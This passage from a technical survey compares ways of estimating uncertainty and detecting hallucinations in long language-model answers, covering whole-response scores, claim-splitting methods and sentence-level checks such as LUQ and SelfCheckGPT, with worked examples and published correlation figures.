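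This supports the broader finding in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) that pairwise relevance scores work better than mutual entailment on long sentences. But Nguyen and colleagues studied single sentences and left paragraphs to future work. On long biographies, the similarity f may be nearly the same for every pair of different answers, whatever the prompt. With ten answers, τ set to 1, and a similarity of 1 between each answer and itself, U is about −2.46 for every prompt if an entailment model scores all other pairs near 0, and about −3.30 if embeddings score them near 1. Similarity based on shared word sequences should vary more, but it depends on wording as well as facts.

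### Looser rules for grouping

Another option is to keep the groups but ignore small differences. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) did this with responses of up to 1,000 tokens from six models that answer questions about images. It used a language model to judge entailment, with instructions to ignore "wording or detail level" and check whether one response's core claim covered the other's. It looked for cases where one model's answers were unusually uniform and differed from the other models' answers, such as a fixed opinion about a company.

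Of the 142 flagged cases, 96% had zero entropy, meaning all ten responses fell into one group. Low entropy was part of the flagging rule, so this share is not typical of all prompts. Human reviewers confirmed 137 of the flagged cases, so the loose rule suited its purpose.

An opinion can stay the same when many details change, but a biography's accuracy depends on its details. If the judge treats "she was a chemist born in 1921" as the core claim of all four Lindqvist responses, it puts them in one group and the entropy falls from 1.39 to 0. This drop comes entirely from the judge's instruction, and the score no longer reflects the conflict between 1958 and 1961.

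A rule could instead group answers unless they contradict each other. This tolerates omissions, but the result can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose each new answer joins the first group whose first member it doesn't contradict. If R0 comes first, R2 and R3 join it, but R1 forms its own group because it gives a different year, and the entropy is 0.56. If R2 comes first, all the others can join it because it doesn't mention the prize, and the entropy is 0. R0 and R1 are then in the same group even though they contradict each other.

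*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) has a strict mode, which filters out contradictions before merging answers, and a loose mode, which uses only the strongest entailment score. If one-way entailment is enough, R0 and R3 merge and the four responses form three groups, with an entropy of 1.04. So the same four texts can score 0, 0.56, 1.04 or 1.39, depending on the grouping rule and sometimes on their order.

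### Long inputs to entailment models

These calculations assume that the entailment model processes both answers in full and classifies them correctly, but some implementations truncate the input to save computation. In two of its experiments with short answers, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) limits each pair to 100 tokens in total and shortens the longer answer first.

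The same limit would reduce two 250-word biographies to roughly their first 40 words each, if the software cuts from the end. The model might then rate them as equivalent because their openings agree, even if the rest conflicts and the full test would have counted that disagreement.

A model with a higher input limit can process all the text, but it must still reduce dozens of supported, missing and conflicting claims to one label. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by computing semantic entropy separately for each claim.

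## How well whole-response scores predict factual accuracy

The calculations so far suggest that whole-response scores barely vary when answers are long. A score with a narrow range can still be useful if its small differences track accuracy, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the range. Biographies may also suit these scores, because when a model has little information about a person, each sample may describe a different invented life, and the samples then differ in far more than one claim.

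### Six models in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested several whole-response uncertainty scores on six models that newer ones have since replaced. They sampled several biographies of each person at temperature 0.7, computed each score from the samples, and correlated it with the FActScore of the first biography. The table gives the Pearson correlations for four of the scores. A more negative correlation means the score predicts factual accuracy better.

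| Model | Number of groups | Graded count | Semantic entropy | BERTScore similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.08 | −0.37 | – | −0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.12 | −0.30 | – | −0.68 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.53 | −0.73 | – | −0.67 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.26 | −0.49 | −0.56 | −0.70 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.21 | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.56 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.20 | −0.61 | −0.59 | −0.38 |

The number of groups is the simplest score, a count of the different meanings among the samples. The graded count replaces yes-or-no equivalence with degrees of similarity. It starts from a table S of the similarities between all pairs of answers and a diagonal matrix D that holds the sum of each row. If λₖ are the eigenvalues of I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), the score is

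U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

When every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers form separate groups, U equals the number of groups. When ten answers all have the same similarity s to one another, U is 1 + 9(1 − s)/(1 + 9s), which is 5.3 for s = 0.1 and 1.8 for s = 0.5. A strict test that rejects every pair counts ten groups in both cases. The graded count had the stronger correlation for all six models, so reducing each comparison to yes or no discards useful information.

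This version of semantic entropy weights the groups by the model's token probabilities, so it can vary even if every answer is alone in its group. That may explain why its figures look too good for a score stuck at its maximum. An entropy computed from those probabilities without grouping reached −0.32 to −0.44 on the same three models, which suggests that grouping still helped.

GPT-4's accuracy was hard for every method to predict. The model declined about 13% of the prompts, mostly those about obscure people, and most of its remaining answers had high accuracy and low uncertainty, so there was little variation to predict. Even LUQ, Zhang and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method, reached only −0.60 with GPT-4, compared with −0.71 to −0.85 with the other models.

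Human grading gave nearly the same correlations as FActScore's automatic grading, so the automatic grading doesn't explain the weak results. Three people graded 50 of Yi-34B-Chat's biographies. The number of groups had a correlation of −0.24 with their grades and −0.26 with FActScore, while BERTScore similarity had correlations of −0.66 and −0.67. On descriptions of 180 diseases, the number of groups was again almost useless as a predictor for the two models tested (−0.08 and −0.11), while BERTScore similarity had correlations of −0.42 and −0.64.

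#### Two biographies with low uncertainty

In two case studies, Yi-34B-Chat wrote biographies of the actors Chadwick Boseman and Jonathan Haagensen. The Boseman biography was mostly accurate and the Haagensen biography largely false, but the whole-response scores gave both low uncertainty. One sample described Haagensen as a Dane born in Copenhagen in 1979. The other two described him as a Brazilian born in Rio de Janeiro, but one gave the year as 1983 and the other as 1974. All three described a model who became an actor, so their topic and structure were much the same.

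Zhang and colleagues blame such results on similarity scores that are too high for long texts, rather than on tests that are too strict. Two chosen examples show how much disagreement a whole-response score can miss, but not how often this happens.

The accurate case contains a smaller conflict over Boseman's year of birth, which one sample gives as 1976 and the other two give as 1977. All three report that he died on 28 August 2020 at the age of 43. Because his birthday is in November, only 1976 is consistent with that age. A low uncertainty score for the whole biography does not show that the birth year needs checking.

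#### Choosing between models

Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to choose between answers from Tulu-2-70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Vicuna-33B. For each person, they kept the answer from the model with the lowest uncertainty. Tulu, the best of the three, averaged 47.2% accuracy on its own, counting refusals as zero. Selecting by BERTScore similarity gave 47.6%, and another whole-response score lowered accuracy to about 43%. LUQ raised it to 52.8%.

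BERTScore similarity ranked one model's answers by factual accuracy fairly well but was almost no help in choosing between models. This may be because models vary their wording to different degrees, so the same similarity score can mean different things for different models.

### How BERTScore compares two texts

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, a different team, designed the measure to compare machine translations and image captions with human-written references. A language model first computes a vector for each token in its context. BERTScore then matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, wherever that token appears. For texts x and y with |x| and |y| tokens, it computes

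R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

R measures how well y covers the tokens of x, and P measures how well x covers the tokens of y. F, the usual score, combines the two. In the Lindqvist example, "Bergen" in R0 can match "Bergen" in R1 even though the responses give their facts in a different order. BERTScore therefore already aligns small parts of the texts, whereas a pooled embedding averages them before comparison. This may be why BERTScore often predicts accuracy better than the cosine between whole-response embeddings.

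However, token matching doesn't distinguish a contradiction from an omission. The closest match for "1958" in R1 is probably "1961", another year in a similar sentence. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.8 and every other token in the 300-token biography matches perfectly. The wrong year then lowers R by 0.2/300, or about 0.0007. If the sample instead leaves out the prize, perhaps ten tokens have only unrelated words to match. At a cosine similarity of 0.5 each, they lower R by about 0.017, or 25 times as much.

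An optional setting gives more weight to rare tokens, so a name counts for more than "was". This would make a wrong name affect the score more, but it would also increase the penalty for leaving the name out.

BERTScore values also tend to fall within a narrow range. The usual correction subtracts b, the average score of random sentence pairs, and divides by 1 − b. This makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change how texts rank.

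### Five models in 2026

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares whole-response scores with claim-level scores on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison used 500 prompts for biographies and 400 for facts about the chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains with the longest Wikipedia articles, 100 from each category. Each model wrote one audited response and ten sampled responses to every prompt.

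Gemini 2.5 Flash applied the FActScore procedure to the audited responses, using each subject's Wikipedia article as the reference. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also being tested, GPT-4o regraded 400 claims from each of four models. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of them, and agreement was no higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash's own claims than on GPT-4o's.

The main claim-level score is *average claim support*. An entailment model estimates the probability that each sampled response entails each claim in the audited response. The score is the average of these probabilities over all m samples and all claims in the set A:

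C = (1/|A|) Σₐ (1/m) Σⱼ P(yⱼ entails a)

It resembles the average support fraction, with probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts. For the whole-response scores, Bouchard and colleagues used methods designed for short answers, unchanged, as a baseline. *Non-contradiction* is 1 minus the probability that two complete responses contradict each other. For all these scores, higher values mean more confidence, so a useful score correlates positively with accuracy. The table gives the range of Pearson correlations across the five models.

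| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, reversed | 0.31 to 0.47 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.37 to 0.56 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| Non-contradiction | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| Average claim support | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |

On biographies, average claim support predicted factual accuracy better than BERTScore for every model. The gain in correlation was 0.12 to 0.15 for the Gemini and Llama models but only 0.01 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With 500 biographies, a correlation near 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.01 means little. For the two GPT models, splitting biographies into claims would have barely helped someone who only wanted to rank them by accuracy.

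Semantic entropy also did better than the strict calculation implies. This version uses only group sizes, so a correlation of 0.31 or more means these sizes varied between prompts. The entailment model may have missed some differences between responses, or biographies of well-known people may have matched more fully than the calculation assumes.

Whole-response scores may also have done better because the biographies were short, averaging 80 to 96 words depending on the model, compared with 206 to 307 in the 2024 test. The newer results are therefore weak evidence of how these scores perform on answers of several hundred words.

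#### Different prompts, different ranking

On the science and geography prompts, cosine similarity and BERTScore lost most of their ability to predict factual accuracy, and semantic entropy kept some only for GPT-4o-mini. Non-contradiction between whole responses had the highest correlation with accuracy of any score for GPT-4o-mini (0.62), and it outperformed average claim support for all five models.

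This isn't strong evidence for comparing whole responses, because the two scores also differ in whether they measure contradiction or support. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged non-contradiction over individual claims, the result beat whole-response non-contradiction for four of the five models. Most of the change in ranking therefore seems to come from measuring contradiction rather than support.

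Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging noisier claim scores may explain part of the change. The choice of subjects may also contribute. In the 2024 dataset, biographies of obscure people tended to have lower accuracy and higher uncertainty, so a score could do well just by separating familiar people from unfamiliar ones. The science and geography prompts cover only subjects with long Wikipedia articles, which makes this difference smaller. The overlap between two samples may then depend more on which facts each one includes than on how much the model has learned about the subject.

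No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations, so a good correlation on biographies is weak evidence that a score will work on other subjects.

### When length affects both the score and the grade

A correlation can also be misleading if response length affects both the uncertainty score and the measure of accuracy. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with short answers to questions in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, changing only how they graded correctness. When they graded by word overlap or embedding similarity with a reference answer, an answer's length seemed to predict errors about as well as some uncertainty methods. When a language model graded the answers instead, length was the worst predictor of those tested.

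The language model's grades also agreed better with human judgements of 450 answers. FActScore uses a language model as a grader too, which should reduce the problem, but the model being graded can still raise its FActScore by writing less. Researchers could check for this by correlating each biography's word count with its FActScore.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, propose a way to remove the effect of length from uncertainty scores, mainly those based on token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens makes long outputs look uncertain, because each factor is at most 1. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, but in their tests this made long outputs look too certain.

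The method fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty u from the output's length |y|, then keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted values:

û = α|y| + β

corrected uncertainty = u − û

Suppose the line predicts 0.3 for a 50-word answer and 0.6 for a 200-word answer. If their actual scores are 0.5 and 0.7, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.1, so the shorter answer now counts as more doubtful.

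Sometimes quality does change with length, and the correction should preserve that. In such cases, Vashurin and colleagues use graded examples to fit a second line, q̂, that predicts quality from length, and subtract it as well. If quality falls with length, this raises the uncertainty scores of longer outputs again.

They measured the benefit by discarding the most uncertain outputs first and recording how much the average quality of the rest improved. On their scale, 0 corresponds to random discarding and 1 to a perfect ranking. For translations, the correction raised the result for whole-sequence probability by 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the quality measure. The correction made almost no difference to the result for a score based on word overlap between samples on translations or maths problems, and raised it by 0.03 on summaries.

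The overlap score depended little on length in translations and summaries, so there was little to correct. In the maths problems, its uncertainty rose with length while accuracy fell, so the second line restored much of what the first had removed.

These results don't show whether the correction would help with biographies. The summaries were one sentence long, and Vashurin and colleagues didn't test embeddings or groups of equivalent answers. Liu and Shu's results suggest that some embeddings depend on length much more than word overlap did here. But if a score is the same for every prompt, no correction for length can make it useful, because the fitted line would be flat and every corrected score would be zero.

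### Ranking answers without locating errors

A correlation of 0.55 means that a linear prediction from the score accounts for about 30% of the variation in accuracy between responses. The score can help someone decide which biographies to check first, but not what to check within each one.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies contained about 22 claims on average, and Wikipedia supported about 72% of the claims that Bouchard and colleagues graded. A typical biography has about six unsupported claims. A whole-response score doesn't show which claims these are, so rejecting the biography for a low score also discards about 16 supported claims, and accepting it for a high score keeps any errors.

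Bouchard and colleagues make the same point about BERTScore and the other whole-response scores, even where these are competitive with claim-level methods at ranking responses. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) introduces ways to adapt short-answer methods to long text. To find the six unsupported claims, a method must split the response into claims and score each one separately.

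## Splitting an answer into claims

*Decomposition* divides an answer into short units that a method can score separately. The choice of units determines how much each fact counts towards the average score and what a sampled response must contain to support a unit.

### From an answer to a list of claims

Many methods start by splitting the answer into sentences with standard software. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) also includes some neighbouring sentences with each one as context. For example, the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be advice or a report of what a company did, and only the line above the list shows which.

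A language model then extracts the claims. Bouchard and colleagues give the model the whole response and a prompt that requires one fact per line, usually in the form subject, verb, object. One of the prompt's worked examples divides a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims, three of which concern the same role: Collins was the Command Module Pilot, was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.

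Each claim must make sense alone, because the entailment model receives it without the surrounding sentences. The prompt therefore rules out pronouns as subjects. R0's second sentence becomes "Mara Lindqvist trained as a chemist" and "Mara Lindqvist won the Norell Prize in 1958". If "she" remained, a statement about Lindqvist's sister in a sampled response could be counted as support for a claim about Lindqvist.

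The next step removes opinions, which no reference can confirm or refute. Bouchard and colleagues use a second prompt to label each claim objective or subjective, and keep only the objective ones. This filter is necessary because the extraction prompt doesn't exclude opinions. One of its example claims is that Emory University has a strong athletics program. Metropolitansky and Larson remove unverifiable material before extracting claims. They had three people label sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and only 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim.

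Merging duplicates is easy when two claims have identical wording. The four extraction methods that Metropolitansky and Larson compared produced 73,681 claims, including 452 exact repeats. Overlapping claims are harder to merge. If the response got Collins's role wrong, all three claims about it would be false, but a wrong year would make only one false, so the role gets more weight than the year. Keeping only the most detailed claim removes this extra weight, but a low score then doesn't show whether the role or the year is in doubt.

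### Sentences, factoids and atomic claims

The units an answer is split into vary in size. Farquhar and colleagues use *factoids*, which can contain several facts, while an *atomic claim* is meant to contain only one.

| Unit | Example from R0 | What it favours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | She trained as a chemist and won the Norell Prize in 1958. | Low cost, original context | One score covers several facts |
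| Factoid | Mara Lindqvist was a chemist who won the Norell Prize in 1958. | Context, and questions with a single correct answer | Can still mix true and false parts |
| Atomic claim | Mara Lindqvist won the Norell Prize in 1958. | Locating an error | More comparisons, and context is easily lost |

Atomic claims suit direct comparison better than questioning, since a question such as "What was her profession?" may have several correct answers.

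Answers in the 2026 comparison by Bouchard and colleagues contained about 25 claims, or roughly five per sentence. The longer biographies that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2024 contained 36 to 52 claims. The 2026 biographies had one claim for every 3.9 words, compared with one for every 5.4 words in 2024. The splitter may explain part of this difference, but the models and prompts had changed too.

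A sentence with five claims is correct only if all five are. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were correct, so if errors were independent, only about 19% of five-claim sentences would be entirely correct. In fact, 46% of sentences were correct, which suggests that errors cluster in the same sentences. Across all five models and both sets of prompts, 65% to 79% of claims were correct but only 35% to 58% of sentences were, so many sentences count as wrong even though most of their content is right.

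Sentences with several claims are also hard to judge. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how an entailment model can accept a whole statement even though the evidence contradicts one of its three parts, because support for the other two can outweigh the contradiction. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly found that statements with several parts passed verification with only partial evidence.

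Graders also disagree more about sentences than about claims. When Bouchard and colleagues compared grading by GPT-4o and Gemini, the two models agreed on about 90% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. The best AUROC for each combination of model and prompt set ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and from 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences.

### How the splitting rule changes the score

In the running example, "won the Norell Prize in 1958" has a support fraction of 1/3. A finer split gives two claims, "Lindqvist won the Norell Prize" and "Lindqvist's prize was awarded in 1958". R1 and R3 support the first claim, so its support fraction is 2/3. Only R3 supports the second, so its support fraction is still 1/3. The split shows the samples disagree about the year rather than about whether Lindqvist won.

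The table shows R0 split by four different rules. The last column shows the share of units that would be correct if Lindqvist really won in 1961 and everything else in R0 were true.

| Splitting rule | Units | Average support fraction | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Four claims, as before | 4 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Prize and year separated | 5 | 0.73 | 80% |
| The same, plus "Lindqvist was born" and "Lindqvist received training" | 7 | 0.81 | 86% |

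The responses are the same in every row. Separating the year from the prize lowers the average support slightly but raises the share of correct claims. Adding two trivial claims raises both. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that factuality scores in general change with the number of claims a text is divided into. An average support of 0.75 from one splitter is therefore not comparable with 0.75 from another.

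There is also no obvious point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This can be split into one claim per state, and the claim about California can be split further until one of the pieces is "California exists". For this reason, they don't count atomicity as a measure of quality. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites earlier work in which different splitters produced averages of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography.

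*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed splitting rule works poorly across texts with different densities of facts. Some methods therefore split selectively. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for example, splits only some of the sentences that an entailment model labels neutral.

### Keeping enough context

In the running example, the claim about the year needs the words "Lindqvist's prize". Without them, a splitter might produce "The Norell Prize was awarded in 1958", which would be true of any annual prize. R1's statement that Lindqvist won in 1961 doesn't contradict this version, so the score no longer reflects the conflict between the responses.

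Gunjal and Durrett describe such claims as too atomic. In their example, a model writes that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Without the word "footballer", a document about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm the claim. They propose *molecular facts*, which meet two conditions:

- *Decontextuality*: read alone, the claim is true in exactly the same circumstances as it was in the original answer.
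- *Minimality*: the claim adds as little as possible. Among the rewrites m that meet the first condition, the best is the one with the largest E(m), the set of documents that fully support it.

"The Swedish footballer" is a good addition because many documents about Jansson mention it. Adding Jansson's date of birth and club would also identify Jansson, but a document that left out either detail would no longer fully support the claim.

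The same thing can happen with sampled responses. All three samples support "Mara Lindqvist trained as a chemist". If the splitter writes "Mara Lindqvist, who was born in Bergen, trained as a chemist", the support fraction falls to 2/3 because R3 omits Bergen, and her well-supported profession looks doubtful.

Gunjal and Durrett measured this risk with 812 claims from ChatGPT responses. They had GPT-4 add context to atomic claims, using either a simple prompt or a more restrictive one from SAFE, an existing fact-checking system. When a rewritten claim contained more than one fact, they generated an article that supported the original fact but left out one of the additions. They then checked whether the verdict changed from supported to unsupported.

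It did so for 13.4% of all claims with the simple prompt and 3.9% with the restrictive one. Gunjal and Durrett reviewed these cases by hand and judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of them, respectively, contained too much context, or about 9.7% and 1.7% of all claims. At the average rate of close to 6%, an answer with 15 claims would have a 60% chance of containing at least one such error if the errors were independent. But the articles omitted the added facts on purpose, so these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable, not how many would fail in ordinary use.

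Their own method prompts GPT-4 to determine whether several people or things share the same name. If so, GPT-4 adds one distinguishing detail, such as a profession, to the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this relies on the model's memory rather than on the text, and so could introduce new errors.

*Claimify*, a splitter built by Metropolitansky and Larson, extracts nothing from a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning even with its context. This avoids checking a misreading, but it leaves the whole sentence without a score, including any clear parts. Anyone using such a splitter to audit an answer should mark these sentences as unchecked rather than treat them as reliable.

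Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether missing context changes a fact-checker's verdict. They wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. Some of these differences may come from the searches rather than the wording, because each version had its own search results.

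### How often splitters make mistakes

FActScore's original splitter, from 2023, gives a language model a few worked examples and has it divide each sentence into facts. *VERISCORE* (2024) points out that this splitter leaves pronouns in place, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", and extracts every claim, including those no one could verify. SAFE added steps to replace vague references and remove irrelevant claims. These steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims when GPT-4 handled them one after another, and they also removed some verifiable claims.

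People and models don't always agree on how many claims a sentence contains. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT extracted more from 48 of them and fewer from 18.

Metropolitansky and Larson provide the most detailed comparison of splitters. They ran four on 396 Copilot answers, all with the same GPT-4o model, including DnD, which extracts claims and adds context in a single prompt. They also broke the sentences into separate details and checked which details the claims covered.

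| Splitter | Claims | Claims the answer entails | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| *VERISCORE* | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

DnD covers the most verifiable details, but about 11% of its claims (roughly 3,000) don't follow from the answers. Sampled responses are unlikely to support a claim that the splitter invented, so the audited response would seem unreliable because of something it never stated. VERISCORE almost never invents claims, but it misses 44% of the verifiable details, and an error in one of those would receive no score.

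GPT-4o did both the splitting and most of the grading in this comparison, and the researchers had designed one of the four splitters. However, they checked the grading of 80 sampled claims by hand. GPT-4o's entailment verdicts differed from theirs on five claims, while a standard entailment model's differed on 12 or 32, depending on the setup.

Smaller checks from 2026 found fewer serious mistakes. Bouchard and colleagues read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated its source response, 13 needed more context, and the model missed three claims. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 text segments. Five had slightly altered meanings, three were incompletely split, two contained unresolved references, and one had an uninformative claim. Correcting the 11 splits changed their scores by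 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged across all 120 segments.

Results for the same splitter can also vary between tests. *TriQua* (2026) found that VERISCORE's claims were the most likely to make sense on their own, but that the source entailed them less often than it entailed TriQua's. Metropolitansky and Larson, however, found almost no unsupported claims from VERISCORE. TriQua stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers. A qualifier could keep 1958 attached to Lindqvist's prize, so that the year doesn't become a separate claim.

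### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Even an accurate split may not lead to a better verdict. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared judging a whole text at once with judging its claims separately and combining the verdicts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones. Guessing gives 50%.

On statements from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of MiniCheck, a stronger checker, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On ChatGPT responses, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. When a model reviewed and corrected those splits, accuracy rose to 67.0%, so poor splitting probably caused much of the loss.

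Hu and colleagues sort the mistakes into four types: missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. FActScore's splitter tended to split too much, while VERISCORE's tended to omit context. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the stronger checker, also found that splitting did not consistently improve accuracy and made checking two to four times as expensive.

Each claim adds a chance of a bad split, missing evidence or a wrong verdict. This matters most when one wrong verdict can change the result for the whole text. Averaging support over 25 claims is less sensitive to a single mistake. Keeping the individual scores also shows which claims are in doubt, though these experiments didn't measure that benefit.

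The benefit of splitting also depends on whether each claim has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about 0.06 on one dataset when each claim came with its own evidence. When the same evidence was repeated for every claim, splitting made almost no difference. Comparing each claim with a complete sampled response is closer to the repeated-evidence setup, because the relevant passage may be only one sentence of that response.

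### When the score and the grade share a splitter

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of LUQ, called LUQ-Atomic, that scores atomic claims instead of sentences. Its correlation with FActScore was stronger than LUQ's for all six models, by 0.02 to 0.06. With Yi-34B-Chat, for example, the correlation was −0.80 for LUQ-Atomic and −0.74 for LUQ. But ChatGPT extracted the claims for both LUQ-Atomic and FActScore, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this may be unfair to methods that don't split answers in this way.

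The Lindqvist table shows how using the same splitter for the uncertainty score and the accuracy grade could raise their correlation without making the score better at finding errors. Adding "Lindqvist was born" and "Lindqvist received training" raised both the average support and the share of correct claims. If a splitter adds many such trivial claims to some biographies and few to others, the score and the grade will shift together. A shared omission has a similar effect, because if the splitter misses the prize, a wrong year for it affects neither the score nor the grade.

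LUQ's lead over whole-response scores doesn't depend on this advantage, because the original version scores sentences without using ChatGPT to split them. The further gain from atomic claims is harder to interpret, because the experiment changed the unit size and introduced the shared splitter at the same time.

The same concern applies to the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims for both average claim support and the accuracy grade. Some of claim support's lead over BERTScore may therefore come from the shared splitter. Regrading with GPT-4o doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4o graded the same extracted claims.

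To test scores for individual claims, the uncertainty score and the accuracy grade must refer to the same claims, so some sharing of the splitter is unavoidable. For whole answers, researchers could use one splitter for the uncertainty score and a different model and prompt for the accuracy grade. If LUQ-Atomic still kept its lead, a shared splitter could not explain it. Zhang and colleagues left that test to future work.

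## Matching claims when the order and wording change

After splitting two responses into claims, a method has to match the claims across them. The simplest rule pairs them by position, as in this table for R0 and R1.

| Position | R0 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in 1921 | Won the Norell Prize in 1961 |
| 2 | Born in Bergen | Trained as a chemist |
| 3 | Trained as a chemist | Born in Bergen |
| 4 | Won the Norell Prize in 1958 | Born in 1921 |

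No row matches, although the responses agree on three of the four claims. A single omission can have the same effect. If a sample repeated R0 but left out the birth year, every other claim would move up one place.

Pairing by position suits answers whose order carries meaning. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) scores outputs such as matrices by comparing each entry with the correct entry in the same position. It also tests dynamic alignment of the two sequences, which changes the results on some tasks. An alignment that allows gaps can handle an omitted claim. But if it keeps both lists in order, it can pair only one of the three shared claims in R1, which appear in reverse order.

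### Testing each claim against a whole response

Order stops mattering if a method splits only the audited response and leaves the samples whole. An entailment model then reads a complete sampled response as the *premise*, the text it takes to be true, and one claim as the *hypothesis*, the text it judges. With m samples y₁ to yₘ, the support for claim a is

support(a) = (1/m) Σⱼ P(yⱼ entails a)

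Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 gives the support fractions in the running example: 3/3 for both the birth year and the profession, 2/3 for Bergen, and 1/3 for the prize in 1958. R1 adds 1 to the numerator for each of the three claims it shares with R0, wherever they appear in its text.

Manakul and colleagues used this test in 2023, with sentences in place of claims. They compared it with other ways of checking a sentence against 20 samples:

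- *Best sentence*: find the most similar sentence in each sample by BERTScore, and average these similarities.
- *Rarest word*: find the word in the sentence that occurs least often across all the responses.
- *Entailment model*: use each complete sample as the premise.
- *Prompt*: show a language model the complete sample and ask whether it supports the sentence, yes or no.

The rarest-word method needs no matching, and it works on the Lindqvist responses. The rarest word in R0's second sentence is "1958", which occurs twice across the four responses, while "chemist" occurs four times. The method would fail if the samples said "studied chemistry" instead of "chemist".

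The test used 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Manakul and colleagues labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found something false in 73% of them. The first two columns of the table give the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 100 and random guessing scores the percentage of sentences in the target group. The last column gives the Pearson correlation with human scores for whole passages.

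| Method | All sentences with errors | Wholly false sentences in partly true passages | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| Best sentence | 82.0 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |

The two methods that check whether the whole sample supports a sentence did best at finding sentences with errors. The middle column excludes passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented, so a method has to separate false sentences from true ones within a passage. In that column, the entailment model did no better than the best-sentence method, and only the prompt method kept a clear lead. The methods also differ in how they judge agreement, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from reading the whole sample.

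### From SelfCheckGPT to LUQ

Zhang and colleagues built LUQ on the same test in 2024. LUQ checks each sentence of a response against every other response, and LUQ-Atomic does the same with claims. Both leave out the neutral label and compare only the model's raw scores for entailment (e) and contradiction (c):

P(entail) = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

Zhang and colleagues chose an entailment score over SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score because a response can avoid contradicting a sentence by being irrelevant to it. But SelfCheckGPT's formula uses the same raw entailment and contradiction scores, with the contradiction term, exp(c), in the numerator. The choice makes no difference because the two results always add up to 1.

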